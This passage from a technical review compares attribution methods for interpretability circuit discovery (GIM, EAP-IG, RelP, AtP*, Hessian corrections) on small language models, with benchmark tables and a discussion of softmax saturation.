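| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, John and Mary | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.21 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Gemma-2 2B, John and Mary | 1.29 | 3.20 | n/a | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.49 | 1.64 | n/a | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2 2B, easy science questions | 1.08 | 1.53 | n/a | 1.94 | 2.36 |

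GIM leads in five of the six settings and is just behind exact patching in the sixth. On CMD, it does about as well as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones, since the CMD test selects edges by absolute score, ignoring sign.

The five-step Hessian correction beats EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six settings. Better estimates of single-edge effects cannot fully explain this, because exact patching has no estimation error and still produces worse circuits than the Hessian correction in both Qwen settings. This argument assumes that the gap isn't due to some difference between the two evaluations.

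Whether EAP or EAP-IG does better on Llama 3.1 8B depends on the measure, CMD or CPR. Arora and colleagues report CMD scores averaged over five tasks, and the CPR averages below come from the corresponding figures in Edin and colleagues.

| Method | Average CMD (lower is better) | Average CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| RelP | 0.08 | not reported |
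| GIM | not reported | 1.66 |

Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best-performing attribution method on the benchmark, but in their table it is level with EAP on average and ahead of every other method only on the harder science questions. They report whichever variant of RelP did best, so it is hard to judge the effect of freezing attention.

*MIB* also served as the test for a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports particularly good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes one entry that explored ways of combining methods. Its ensemble of EAP-IG and a learned edge mask reached a CPR of 2.23 on GPT-2 Small and 1.88 on Qwen's John and Mary task, ahead of EAP-IG alone in both cases. Better selection can therefore improve circuits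 as much as a better gradient rule, even though it doesn't address saturation directly.

### RelP and IG at the level of neurons

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with ten-step IG on the subject–verb agreement tasks, scoring neurons and SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP gave better circuits in almost every setting with a tenth of the backward passes. About 200 neurons inside the MLPs were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. RelP improved slightly on IG for SAE features of MLP outputs and not at all for SAE features of the residual stream.

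The result held when the scoring used only original prompts and a zero baseline. The analysis of edges between neurons started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. RelP reached more than 80 per cent faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, ahead of the IG version, provided it blocked gradients through the intervening MLPs. Blocking them meant that each edge score measured only one neuron's direct influence on another.

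The agreement task favours methods that freeze attention. As in the capital and country task, the changed word stays in the same position, so RelP can trace the change through the values. A task where the corruption changes where a head attends would be a harder test.

The same limit applies to a circuit they traced for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP identified 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. The experiment supports the proposed steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but it doesn't explain how any head came to attend to the word "Dallas".

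### Accuracy for single heads

Zhang and Wang instead tested how well the methods predict the effect of patching one attention head. The table covers five of their fourteen settings and gives the average error for the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | GIM | Hessian, one step | Hessian, five steps | IG for each head, ten steps |
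|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, John and Mary | 18.1 | 54.7 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1 | 41.4 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 34.1 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B, factual prompts | 51.7 | 77.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | 30.6 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

Five Hessian steps and ten IG steps use the same number of backward passes. The difference between them was statistically clear in only two of nine settings, both in favour of the Hessian correction. Similar results are to be expected, since both methods approximate the same integral. The one-step correction made the estimates much worse for Pythia-410M, where the patch was too large for a single quadratic estimate.

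The errors on factual prompts are harder to explain. The exact integral for one head equals its patching effect, yet both numerical methods are off by about 40 per cent in Gemma-2 2B and 64 per cent in Pythia-410M. Two different methods are unlikely to make the same large error by chance, so the measured patching effect and the integrated quantity may differ in some detail of the set-up.

GIM did significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 settings. It also identified fewer of the most important heads. On factual prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, it found 24 per cent of the top five heads, compared with 46 per cent for attribution patching.

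### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement about GIM arises because the tests measure different quantities. For a redundant attention score, an attribution of 0.036 is about 200 times too high when judged against the effect of patching that score alone. But a circuit built from attributions of 0.0002 could leave out both copies of an important signal, as with the duplicate heads.

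The result also depends on the error measure. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang used 20 prompts and a different measure. GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent, AtP* reduced it to 2.9 per cent, and the one-step Hessian correction reduced it to 1.0 per cent. GIM can therefore improve on attribution patching by one measure and still give wrong estimates for the few heads that matter most.

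Zhang and Wang's AtP* figures are weak evidence about the original method. Their own implementation, as they describe it, approximates the softmax in the backward pass, whereas Kramár and colleagues recompute it exactly. The experiment also scored head outputs and neurons, not the queries and keys for which AtP* recomputes the softmax.

The gain also depends on the model and task. Replacing EAP with EAP-IG multiplies CPR by six on John and Mary sentences in Qwen, but raises it by only a tenth on multiple-choice questions in Gemma. None of these studies reports how saturated the relevant heads were or whether the corruption changed their attention, so we can't attribute the size of a gain to saturation.

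### Whether saturation matters in practice

Researchers disagree about how often the problem arises. *Attribution based parameter decomposition*, a method from Apollo Research, splits a network's weights into components and uses gradients to decide which are active on each input. In an online discussion of the method, a commenter doubted that gradients were accurate enough. The developers replied that removing components one at a time had given similar results, mostly in a small hand-built model, but that plain gradients would probably not suffice for larger networks. In that case, they planned to use IG or, more likely, trained masks.

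Another participant reported that gradient attributions, especially with IG, almost always match the effects of removing components. The first commenter replied that saturated softmaxes are the exception, and an important one, because what a network has learned to do reliably is presumably among the most important parts of its structure. When asked whether the problem occurs in current language models, the commenter cited work by Kramár and colleagues but did not know how common it was.

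The experiments give each side some support. In Pythia-12B, many queries and keys with large effects ranked too low until Kramár and colleagues recomputed the softmax. Zhang and Wang scored about 2,500 SAE features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small on John and Mary sentences, and estimates from a single gradient correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 or better. One feature is usually a small part of the residual stream, so patching it may barely change a head's scores, in which case a linear estimate is accurate.

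Saturation is therefore a serious problem specifically for finding what determines where a head attends when a patch is large enough to redirect it. A high average correlation over thousands of small features is little reassurance in that case, because the few queries and keys that the gradient misses may be the ones that select the answer.

### Choosing a method

| Task | Method | Main limitation |
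|---|---|---|
| Rank the queries and keys of saturated heads | AtP*, followed by activation patching of the top candidates | Misses redundant queries and keys |
| Find the earlier components that direct a saturated head | IG, on a path that changes the head's scores | Depends on the baseline and needs enough steps |
| Find a small circuit that performs a task | GIM and EAP-IG, compared on the same faithfulness test | Scores don't give the effect of patching one edge |
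| Trace information through neurons or features in a large model | RelP | Leaves out why heads attend where they do |
| Measure the effects of a few heads or MLPs | Activation patching | Misses parts that duplicate one another |
| Estimate separate effects for more units than patching can cover | Attribution patching, with IG or the multi-step Hessian correction for doubtful cases | Batching the correction mixes in interactions |

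Zhang and Wang recommend the one-step correction for models with 8 billion parameters or more, because IG for each head takes too long. But for a short list of heads, activation patching is exact and takes less computation, so the correction saves time only when one pass covers many components. Zhang and Wang also mention a newer method, Guided-AP, which patches a few components exactly and uses the errors found there to adjust the estimates for the rest.

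Comparing two methods' scores can help explain why they disagree. If GIM gives a head's key a high score and AtP* gives it almost none, another token probably supplies the same information. Patching both keys together would test that. If AtP* gives the key a high score and the ordinary gradient doesn't, saturation is the more likely cause, and IG on the head's attention scores can then show which earlier components produced them.
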